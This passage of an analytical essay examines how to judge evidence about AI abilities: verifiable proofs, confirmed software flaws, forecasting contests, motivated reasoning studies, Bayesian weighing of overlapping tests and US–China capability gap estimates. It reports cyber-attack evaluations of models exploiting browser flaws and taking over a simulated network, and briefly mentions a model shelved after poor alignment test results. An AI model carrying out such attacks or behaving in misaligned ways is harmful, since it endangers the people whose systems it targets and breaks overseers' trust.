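The fiercest argument has been over whose ideas the proof used. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year on related problems, using models from several companies, including OpenAI. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. They announced it earlier than planned, 12 hours before OpenAI's release, because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken on the problem after learning of the pair's method. Quanta Magazine reported that he also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might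 have gained access to work the pair had done with OpenAI's models.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, and says it later realised that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication. It also says that nobody accessed specific user data, that the two sides' proofs differ significantly, and that Buckmaster and Alpöge came first on the forced Euler problem. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped to improve its models, but concedes that it can't rule this out.

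Checking a proof in Lean can't show whether its author invented the method or copied it, because the proof is equally valid either way. Access logs and training records might show this, but OpenAI holds them. The company offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts, which counts somewhat in its favour, but prompts wouldn't reveal what was in the training data.

Both teams certainly drew heavily on published work. Quanta Magazine traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had used an infinite series of layers to build solutions that break down, but lacked a smooth outside force. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found this work without any leak. Even if OpenAI's account is true, the result is better evidence that the model can finish a promising line of research than that it can start one.

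### Flaws in software

A report of a security flaw can be as easy to check as the Jacobian counterexample. A good report includes an input that makes the program crash or reveal data it should protect. The program's maintainers can confirm the flaw by running that input on their own copy, without access to the model. Once they publish a fix, other programmers can compare the old code with the new.

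Confirmed flaws in widely used software are a useful supplement to AISI's outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which required access to the model and used targets that AISI built. Nobody designed the widely used software as a test, and people may have searched it for years without finding the flaws.

The number of flaws that maintainers have confirmed is a better measure than the developer's own count, which may include false alarms, duplicates and bugs that no attacker could use. Maintainers also judge how serious each flaw is. As with a Lean check, outsiders still can't tell from this confirmation how many false reports the developer's staff weeded out first, or what the search cost. Responsible finders keep a flaw secret until a repair is ready, so when a company announces a large number of flaws, outsiders can usually check only some of them at first.

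### Forecasts

Anyone can check a model's forecast once the outcome is known. The outcome doesn't exist when the model makes the forecast, so it can't be in the training data. A contest that records every forecast before the event also prevents people from publishing only the lucky ones.

The forecasting site Metaculus rewards forecasters for the probability they gave to what actually happened. Its usual comparison between two forecasters on a question is:

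points = 100 × ln(first forecaster's probability / second forecaster's probability)

If one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens, the first scores about 15 points more. Under this scoring rule, forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe.

AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson describes a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that the professionals led by 20 points. On the scale above, a 20-point lead is like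 giving 61% to the right outcome when a rival gives 50%, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1%.

The FutureEval result is the better guide to how AI forecasters compare with good human ones. The winner of a large contest has usually been lucky as well as skilful, and averaging over teams removes some of that luck. Neither result measures a model's ability alone, because a forecasting bot also includes software that searches for news and combines several predictions. Forecasts also can't be scored until the events are decided, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

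### Weaknesses that stay secret

Some results would be easy to check if it were safe to publish them. In late July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had used Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses, spending $100,000 on tokens, according to Willison. In December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had told the US government about further weaknesses. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that they have restricted access to the findings. Outside cryptographers therefore can't judge whether the weaknesses affect a cipher that banks rely on or one that hardly anybody uses.

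The secrecy is reasonable, since a published attack could help criminals before the vulnerable systems were fixed. But it prevents outsiders from checking the result, so they have to judge the claim by its source. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, whose work includes making and breaking codes, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The request is some indirect evidence that the findings are serious, although the agency may have asked as a precaution.

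The companies could offer more evidence without revealing their methods. If an attack works in practice, outsiders could encrypt a message and ask the company to read it. This test wouldn't work for a weakness that is still theoretical. Publishing a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the written finding, would let the companies prove later that they had the finding at that time, but not that the finding was correct.

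### Abilities with nothing to check

Much of what people want from AI, such as good judgement, doesn't produce an output that can be checked without the model. If a firm closes a branch on a model's advice, it can't see what would have happened had the branch stayed open. A single finished piece of work also can't show how reliable a model is.

Most engineering is only partly checkable. A program can pass all its tests and still be insecure, or so tangled that nobody can change it a year later. The problem is milder in mathematics, where Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether anyone can learn from it. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers released with Alpöge, saying it "can only be described as AI slop".

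Public evidence about AI therefore comes disproportionately from fields where answers are easy to check. Developers can also train models more easily in those fields, because a computer can grade the practice work. Marcus says OpenAI's mathematical system might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with no general ability behind it. It is hard to believe that the system has no general ability at all, given the range of things current models can do, but success in mathematics is a poor guide to other work, as GPT-6 Astra's failures on Epoch AI's office tasks showed.

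## Motivated reasoning and how to weigh mixed evidence

Two readers can accept that OpenAI's model proved hundreds of theorems, yet one may see general intelligence and the other a clever use of a proof checker. They may disagree because one knows more about how developers train such models. But people also tend to reach the conclusions they want. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when the wish for a particular answer affects how someone gathers or judges evidence. That wish can come from money, pride, fear, a position taken in public or loyalty to one's country.

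Motivated reasoning can start with the choice of what to read. Someone who hopes that AI is overrated may follow people who post its mistakes, while a shareholder in an AI company may follow people who post its successes. Each can collect hundreds of real examples without learning how often the models fail.

People also demand more of results they dislike. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. A reader who dislikes an AI test result may check the harness, the number of runs and who paid for the test, yet accept a result they like after reading only the headline. Their objections may all be correct, but it is still biased to look for those faults only in the results they dislike.

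Some people change the standard after seeing the result. A sceptic who said AI would have to beat good human forecasters to show understanding may decide, after bots win a contest, that forecasting doesn't require much understanding. An enthusiast may cite a benchmark for a year and start criticising it only after a favourite model loses. Sometimes the standard does need to change, as it did when OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions. It helps to ask whether the person would have raised the same objection to the opposite result.

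### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the best-known experiment on this subject, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students saw each study's result first, then its methods and some criticisms. They rated both studies and reported how far their views had moved, on scales from −8 to 8.

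Guess and Coppock (2020) compare these results with their own, from 118 people who read the same kind of material online in 2014. In the first two rows below, a negative number means people preferred the study that found no deterrence.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much better they thought the pro-deterrence study was done | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
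| How much more convincing they found it | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| How far they said they had moved towards the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Both groups preferred the study that agreed with them, and after reading identical evidence they said they had moved further apart. This doesn't show that evidence only hardens opinions, because everyone read both studies and there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people received for each side, and found that both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence they had received.

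The 1979 figures already suggested this. Reading only the result of the pro-deterrence study moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points towards favouring the death penalty. The opposite result moved both groups the other way. Most of the split appeared after the students had read the methods and criticisms, which gave each side something to object to.

People are also poor judges of how far their own views have moved. According to Guess and Coppock, none of the repeats of the study that measured attitudes both before and after participants saw the evidence has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate views more extreme, but not often. Someone who doubts an AI model's abilities will therefore probably judge a favourable test harshly but still shift their view slightly in the model's favour.

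### Does skill with numbers help?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether people who are good with numbers resist this bias. They showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. For some the study was about a skin cream, and for others it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the gun problem with these figures:

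| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

The table favours gun control, because crime rose in 75% of the cities with it and 84% of those without it. Readers who compare only the raw counts may wrongly conclude that gun control makes crime worse, since crime rose in 223 cities with gun control but fell in only 75, and rose in only 107 cities without it. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the right answer.

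The problem is hard, and 59% of participants got it wrong. Among the top tenth in numeracy, 75% solved the skin cream version but only 57% solved the gun version. People did better on the gun version when the right answer suited their politics, by about 45 percentage points if they were highly numerate and 25 if they were less numerate. Kahan and colleagues argued that numerate people do the full calculation mainly when the quick answer displeases them. The evidence for this was weak even then, since the 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of 16 points.

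The evidence that numerate people are more prone to politically motivated reasoning has since become weaker. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Numeracy helped people just as much when the right answer went against their politics as when it suited them. The paper cites one earlier independent replication that succeeded, six that failed and three with mixed results. A smaller bias remained, as people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited them. Someone who understands statistics can therefore expect to read an AI benchmark more accurately than someone who doesn't, but shouldn't expect to be free of bias.

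### When opposite conclusions are both reasonable

Opposite reactions to the same result don't prove that anyone is biased. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) imagine Alice and Bob glancing at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both can see that White is ahead. Alice believes Smith is playing White and Bob believes Jones is, so without either of them reasoning badly, Alice becomes more confident that Smith will win, and Bob that Jones will.

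Readers could disagree in the same way about OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Those who trust the company's account, that the model did badly in alignment tests, have no reason to think it was weak, while those who suspect companies of using safety as an excuse for disappointing products will lower their estimate of its ability.

Jern and colleagues also show how Bayes' rule could produce the 1979 result. Suppose that 90% of studies on the death penalty point to the truth when most experts are right, but that when most experts are wrong, their bias makes each study equally likely to point either way. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't. Each is also 80% sure that most experts hold the opposite view.

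Now both see one study in favour of deterrence and then one against. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, if most experts are wrong, and 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, if they are right. The conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice and Bob each think the experts disagree with them, so each becomes more confident. Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

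Jern and colleagues claim only that the Stanford students could have reasoned this way and still produced the 1979 data. Their model predicts that supporters who read the favourable study first should have become less confident after reading the unfavourable one, but they became slightly more confident. With 24 students in each group, that could easily be chance.

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) makes a broader objection to two common study designs. In one, researchers describe the same method but switch the result. In the other, they keep the information the same but switch the party that endorses it. Either switch changes more than how welcome the information is. A result that contradicts what someone already knows is less plausible to them as well as less pleasant, and people may have good reasons to trust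 one party's judgement over another's.

The gun experiment has this weakness, because the researchers switched the result. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore also asked people what they already believed about the topic. Controlling for those beliefs reduced the bias only from 9.3 points to 8.1, so they seem to explain little of it, although a survey question measures them only roughly.

### Telling bias from a prior

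*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes a better way to separate the two, a test by the economist Michael Thaler. Participants first give a figure that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. A source that may or may not be reliable then tells them that the true figure is higher or lower. Since they consider both equally likely, neither message is a reason to trust the source more. Yet participants tended to trust the messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. Similarly, someone who thinks a model's score is as likely to be above 60% as below it has no reason to trust a leak that it is above 60% more than a leak that it is below.

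Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a person sees evidence shouldn't affect what they conclude. Little and Nunnari test whether it does. In their first experiment, Americans judged real ballot proposals, and learning which party backed a proposal had no more effect before they saw the arguments than after. In the second, participants had to argue for or against a proposal. Those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against when they learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12% more likely when they knew their side from the start.

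Having to defend a position therefore seems to matter more than seeing a party label. The experiments weren't about AI, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about anyone who has argued one side in public for years, and to read a system card before deciding what to post about it.

One sign of bias that can be seen outside a laboratory is a belief that shifts in a predictable direction. Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people who follow Bayes' rule can't predict which way their own beliefs will move. If they expect next month's news to make them more sceptical, they should be more sceptical already. Suppose someone's estimate that AI will run a small firm unaided by 2030 rises after every piece of news, good or bad. They may have started far too low, but they may also be weighing the news unevenly. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable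 shifts can still be rational, but has to reject some standard Bayesian assumptions to do so.

### How people judge AI

Recent studies find that people's judgements of AI follow their existing opinions, though the studies rarely rule out reasonable priors as the explanation. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people's ratings of how logical a text was depended mainly on their opinion of AI's reasoning, and hardly at all on the writing style. Those who thought AI reasoned poorly tended to overrate texts by people.

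*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot lies with an AI model's help. People who believed they were better than the model at spotting lies tended to depart further from its scores, with a correlation of 0.34. They would also do this if they really were better, so the correlation alone doesn't show bias.

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reviews research in which people who saw a system's weaknesses early went on to underestimate it. People also tend to decide that a model either can or can't do a task, when it may succeed three times in ten.

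A correct objection to a claim about one model may not apply to later models. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) recalls a 2018 claim that machine translation had equalled human translators. Critics showed that the experiment behind it was flawed, but by 2025 the claim looked much more reasonable. By then, someone who remembered only the criticism would have underestimated machine translation.

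### Forecasters err both ways

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to assess, because the outcome eventually becomes known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But both underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

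Forecasts for 2025 were wrong in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the actual best score was 81%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, forecasters guessed too low. Many expected developers to withhold high scores that might attract scrutiny, so part of their error was in predicting what developers would disclose, rather than what models could do. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks overall, but too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

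The AI Futures Project has also graded its own *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. It had predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compares actual and predicted growth in the length of coding task that models complete 80% of the time. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the group's published graph showed, but that graph contained an error, and progress was 1.04 times as fast as the corrected version showed. The published graph is the fairer standard for judging what readers were told, and they can apply it because the group disclosed both figures. The group also concedes that, before METR's trial came out, it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025.

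These errors are not in themselves evidence of motivated reasoning. A group that simply wanted AI to look powerful would have overestimated revenue as well as benchmark scores. The gap between insiders and outsiders is a clearer sign of different motives, or at least of different information. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

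### Who gains from a high or a low estimate

Many people who publish opinions on what AI can do have something to gain from being believed. The table lists some of the pressures on each group, though individual members may not feel them.

| Group | Gain from a high estimate | Gain from a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Customers and investment | Lighter safeguards, if the ability is dangerous |
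| Investors | A higher price for shares they own | A lower price for shares they want to buy |
| Critics | A stronger case for regulation, if they fear AI's power | Vindication, if they have called AI overrated |
| Safety groups | Attention, donations and recruits | Easier relations with developers |
| Evaluators | More demand for tests of dangerous abilities | Continued access, if a developer dislikes alarming results |
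| Workers | Credit for skill with a valuable tool | Protection for their jobs and professional standing |

Workers' concern for their standing can affect what they do as well as what they say. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers switched from their own first answer to an AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when nobody was watching, and in 26.2% when an evaluator could see them switch. The observed workers performed worse as a result. Such workers might well understate AI's usefulness if a manager asked them about it.

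A claim from an interested party can still be easy to check. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes a survey publisher's summary of forecasts of when AI would beat human superforecasters. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, so it would benefit if people believed that date was far off. But it objects that the summary differs substantially from the full report, and anyone can check that by reading both.

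### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) to the claim that a new model can keep a small firm's accounts unaided. The developer then reports good results on its own accounting test. The reader thinks such a report is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2.

Next, an outside tester reports that the model passed. If the tester used its own tasks, the reader might expect a pass 75% of the time if the claim is true and 15% if it is false, a ratio of 5. The new odds are:

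1/4 × 2 × 5 = 2.5, or a 71% probability

But suppose the tester reused many of the developer's tasks and some of its results. If the developer's result was good only because the tasks were easy, the tester's result will probably be good for the same reason. The reader now has to ask how likely the outside pass was, given that the developer's report was already favourable. If the answer is 90% when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, the ratio is only 1.5:

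1/4 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75, or a 43% probability

If a tester merely repeated the developer's figures, its report would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability would stay at 33%, where the developer's report had left it.

The reader can add unfavourable evidence to the same calculation without having to decide which source to believe. If the reader then tries the model and it fails in a way that is half as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds fall from 0.75 to 0.375 and the probability falls to 27%.

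People often overlook this kind of overlap. *Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022) tested whether they do so more when they like the news. Participants took a short IQ test and then received two messages about whether they had scored in the top half. Each message came from a report that was right two times in three. The second message was equally likely to come from a new report or to repeat the first.

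One report of "top half" has a likelihood ratio of 2, and two independent reports have a combined ratio of 4. Two matching messages that may share a source have a ratio of only 2.5. Participants underestimated how likely matching messages were to be repeats. Those who received good news thought the messages were about 4 percentage points more likely to be independent than those who received bad news did. This difference disappeared when the messages were about a random draw instead of participants' own scores, and it was too small to clearly affect what they believed about their scores. Participants made the error even without wishful thinking, which made it only slightly worse.

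A reader can look for overlap between two AI tests by asking who wrote the tasks, who ran the model, whose harness they used and who marked the answers. Twenty articles about the same launch table count as one source. Even two evaluators with separate tasks may both have tested a checkpoint that the developer picked for them.

### Predictions that can be graded

Someone who decides what a result means only after seeing it has plenty of room to favour the conclusion they prefer. Writing down in advance what would change their mind takes most of that room away. In the example above, the reader stood at 33% before the outside test. If the tester uses its own tasks, the reader's figures imply a 35% chance of a pass, which would raise the probability to 71%, and a 65% chance of a failure, which would lower it to 13%. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the two has to equal the starting point:

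0.35 × 71% + 0.65 × 13% = 33%

A reader who would go from 33% to 71% after a pass but stay at 33% after a failure is counting only the evidence for the claim. People who grade forecasts can also commit in advance to what would change their grades. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which assesses Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions about AI, lists these conditions.

A prediction that AI will "probably" do something "soon" can't be graded, because its author can decide later what the words meant. A gradable one has a probability, a deadline and a rule for settling the question. The Brier score then measures how far the probability was from what happened:

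Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In 2025 the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so the forecast's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. The table compares it with two invented forecasts.

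| Forecast | Score now that it has happened | Score if it had not happened by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The 90% forecast did best here, but, as with Metaculus's scoring, exaggerating worsens the score on average. Someone who believes the chance is 60% can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24, if they say 60%, and a worse 0.33 if they say 90%.

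A single score can't separate judgement from luck, so forecasters need to average their scores over dozens of questions. A long record can also help them improve. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a statistical correction based on bots' earlier forecasts improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

Questions with distant deadlines can make a forecasting record misleading. The Millennium forecast could come true in 2026, but nobody could have marked it as failed before 2040. If people grade only the questions already settled, those who expected fast progress will look better than they should. Questions about the next six or twelve months largely avoid this, since they all settle at about the same time.

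## National rivalry

Rivalry between the United States and China affects which AI models governments test, what they publish and which numbers newspapers print. The direction of the resulting bias isn't always obvious. An American official may want Chinese models to look weak, to show that US policy is working, or strong, to justify tighter limits on chip exports. A Chinese developer has reason to make its models look strong at programming, to win customers, and weak at hacking, to avoid bans.

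On 23 July 2026, ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by 6% in June. The estimate came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which does research for investors. The same day, the American and British governments published a joint test in which China's newest model scored less than half as high as its American rivals. Both results can be right because they measure different things.

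### Kimi K3

The Chinese model in the joint test was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot later published them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says the model can sustain long programming sessions with little human oversight and can design chips. The company also calls it "frontier intelligence", which no test could confirm or refute.

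Analysts took the launch seriously. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports a view that it could narrow the gap with the US within "weeks". Investors already had a lot at stake in such judgements. Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, makes the rival GLM models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock-market listing in January to $65 billion in mid-July, about 620 times its 2025 revenue. Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 therefore mattered to shareholders as well as customers.

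CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. It tested K3 together with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and published the results a week after the launch, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). There were two tests:

- ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and earns marks for stages from causing a crash to running any code it likes.
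- The Last Ones is UK AISI's simulated company network, with 32 steps and about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the exact ExploitBench percentages.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
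| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed attempts | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Luck can't explain the ExploitBench result. After 0 successes in 41, the 95% upper bound on K3's rate of gaining full control of such software is about 7%, compared with 49% for the American models. The rate of completed attacks is less certain, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to 45%. But the one success shows that K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in.

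The institutes call the results preliminary and state several limits. They could run only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. The simulated network had no defenders and included a deliberate path for attackers.

### Which American models?

The institutes didn't name the American models behind the 76.2% average. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores for three named models: 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. The unnamed models averaged well above all three, so they were probably newer or tested under more generous conditions. K3 was 44 points behind the unnamed models' average, but 6 to 9 points behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

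That comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 also scored differently in the two reports, with 21.4% in the first and 24.4% in the second. For the first report, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. The joint assessment doesn't specify its harness. A difference in harness or settings could easily explain a three-point gap, but not a 44-point one.

The institutes also tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which makes sense for measuring the most a model can do. However, the public gets those models with the safeguards on, while K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The 44-point gap is therefore relevant to which country's laboratories build the more capable models, but not to what a criminal can use today. If the American models were tested with their safeguards on, K3 might even score higher.

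Low scores don't always embarrass the country whose model receives them. Writing for the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, Shen presented K3's weak result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that, three months later, Moonshot announced it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro does badly on ExploitBench, a reader won't know whether Moonshot couldn't build a model that was better at hacking or chose not to. Once the weights are released, testers can find out more by training the model on hacking tasks and seeing how quickly the ability returns.

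### A gap of 3%

By October, Bloomberg Intelligence had cut its estimate of the gap from 6% to 3%. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, leads with the figure and calls it the lowest on record, but doesn't say which test it came from. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) identifies the test as LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. The article also reports that only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

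The figure is a record only within Bloomberg's series. China Daily also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March. Bloomberg put it at 15% early in the year and 9% in May. The two series must measure different things, and a reader who compared Stanford's March figure with Bloomberg's October one would conclude that China had made no progress.

A small percentage gap in scores can also mean a large percentage gap in failures. Suppose one model passes 94% of tasks and another passes 97%. Their scores differ by about 3%, but the first model fails twice as often, on 6 tasks in every 100 rather than 3. On a job with 20 steps that must all go right, the first model would succeed 29% of the time (0.94²⁰) and the second 54% (0.97²⁰), if the steps are independent.

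CAISI avoids part of this problem by comparing models on a scale of odds, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Arena's ratings use the same spacing. If two models pass a task with probabilities *p* and *q*, then:

gap = 400 × log₁₀[ (*p* / (1 − *p*)) / (*q* / (1 − *q*)) ]

The table shows each measure for three pairs of scores. It treats a score as the chance of passing a task, which is a simplification because ExploitBench gives partial credit.

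| Scores compared | Difference in points | Failures of the weaker model, as a multiple of the stronger's | Gap on the odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% and 97% (invented) | 3 | 2.0 | about 130 |
| DeepSeek and Anthropic on LiveBench | 2.3 | 1.1 | about 30 |
| K3 and US average on ExploitBench | 44 | 2.8 | about 330 |

DeepSeek's LiveBench result is close to Anthropic's on all three measures, so Bloomberg's figure doesn't exaggerate how close these two scores are. But LiveBench may not represent AI ability in general. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of test matters, even when one institute does all the testing.

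| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8% | 98.7% | 0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 5.7 |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 19.3 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 |

Depending on the test, a journalist could truthfully report that China is one point or 36 points behind. The first two tests are saturated, so they leave little room for a gap. PortBench is CAISI's own test and isn't public, so no developer can have trained on it, but nobody in Beijing can check it either. Still, some Chinese experts describe a similar pattern. Yu Xiaohui, former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models broadly match foreign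 ones in basic abilities, do better in some Chinese-language tasks, and are weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Yu had little to gain from pointing out the weaknesses, so the agreement with CAISI is stronger evidence than another American report would be.

### The gap in months

Some researchers express the gap as time. They take a new Chinese model, find the American model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases. Most of the estimates below cover open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese.

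The first estimate comes from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives two, one for short cybersecurity tasks and one for attacks on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, gave China Daily a personal judgement.

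| Source | Model | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Open-weight Chinese models | Several benchmarks | 4 |
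| Zhang Yaqin | Chinese models generally | Personal judgement | 2 to 3 |

The test-based estimates range from four to eight months. National loyalty doesn't explain the spread, since UK AISI alone produced estimates of four and almost seven months for the same model. Zhang's figure is lower than all of them, but it is the only one without a stated method.

A gap in months measures how long ago the leaders had the follower's current abilities, not how long the follower will need to catch up. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model from February. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. The institute warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If they need a year, the gap will grow even though the four-month estimate was correct.

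Counting from release dates also leaves out models that companies have not released, such as the three internal ones that Anthropic revealed in December. The figures therefore compare only released models. The gap between the laboratories' most capable models could be wider or narrower, since Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

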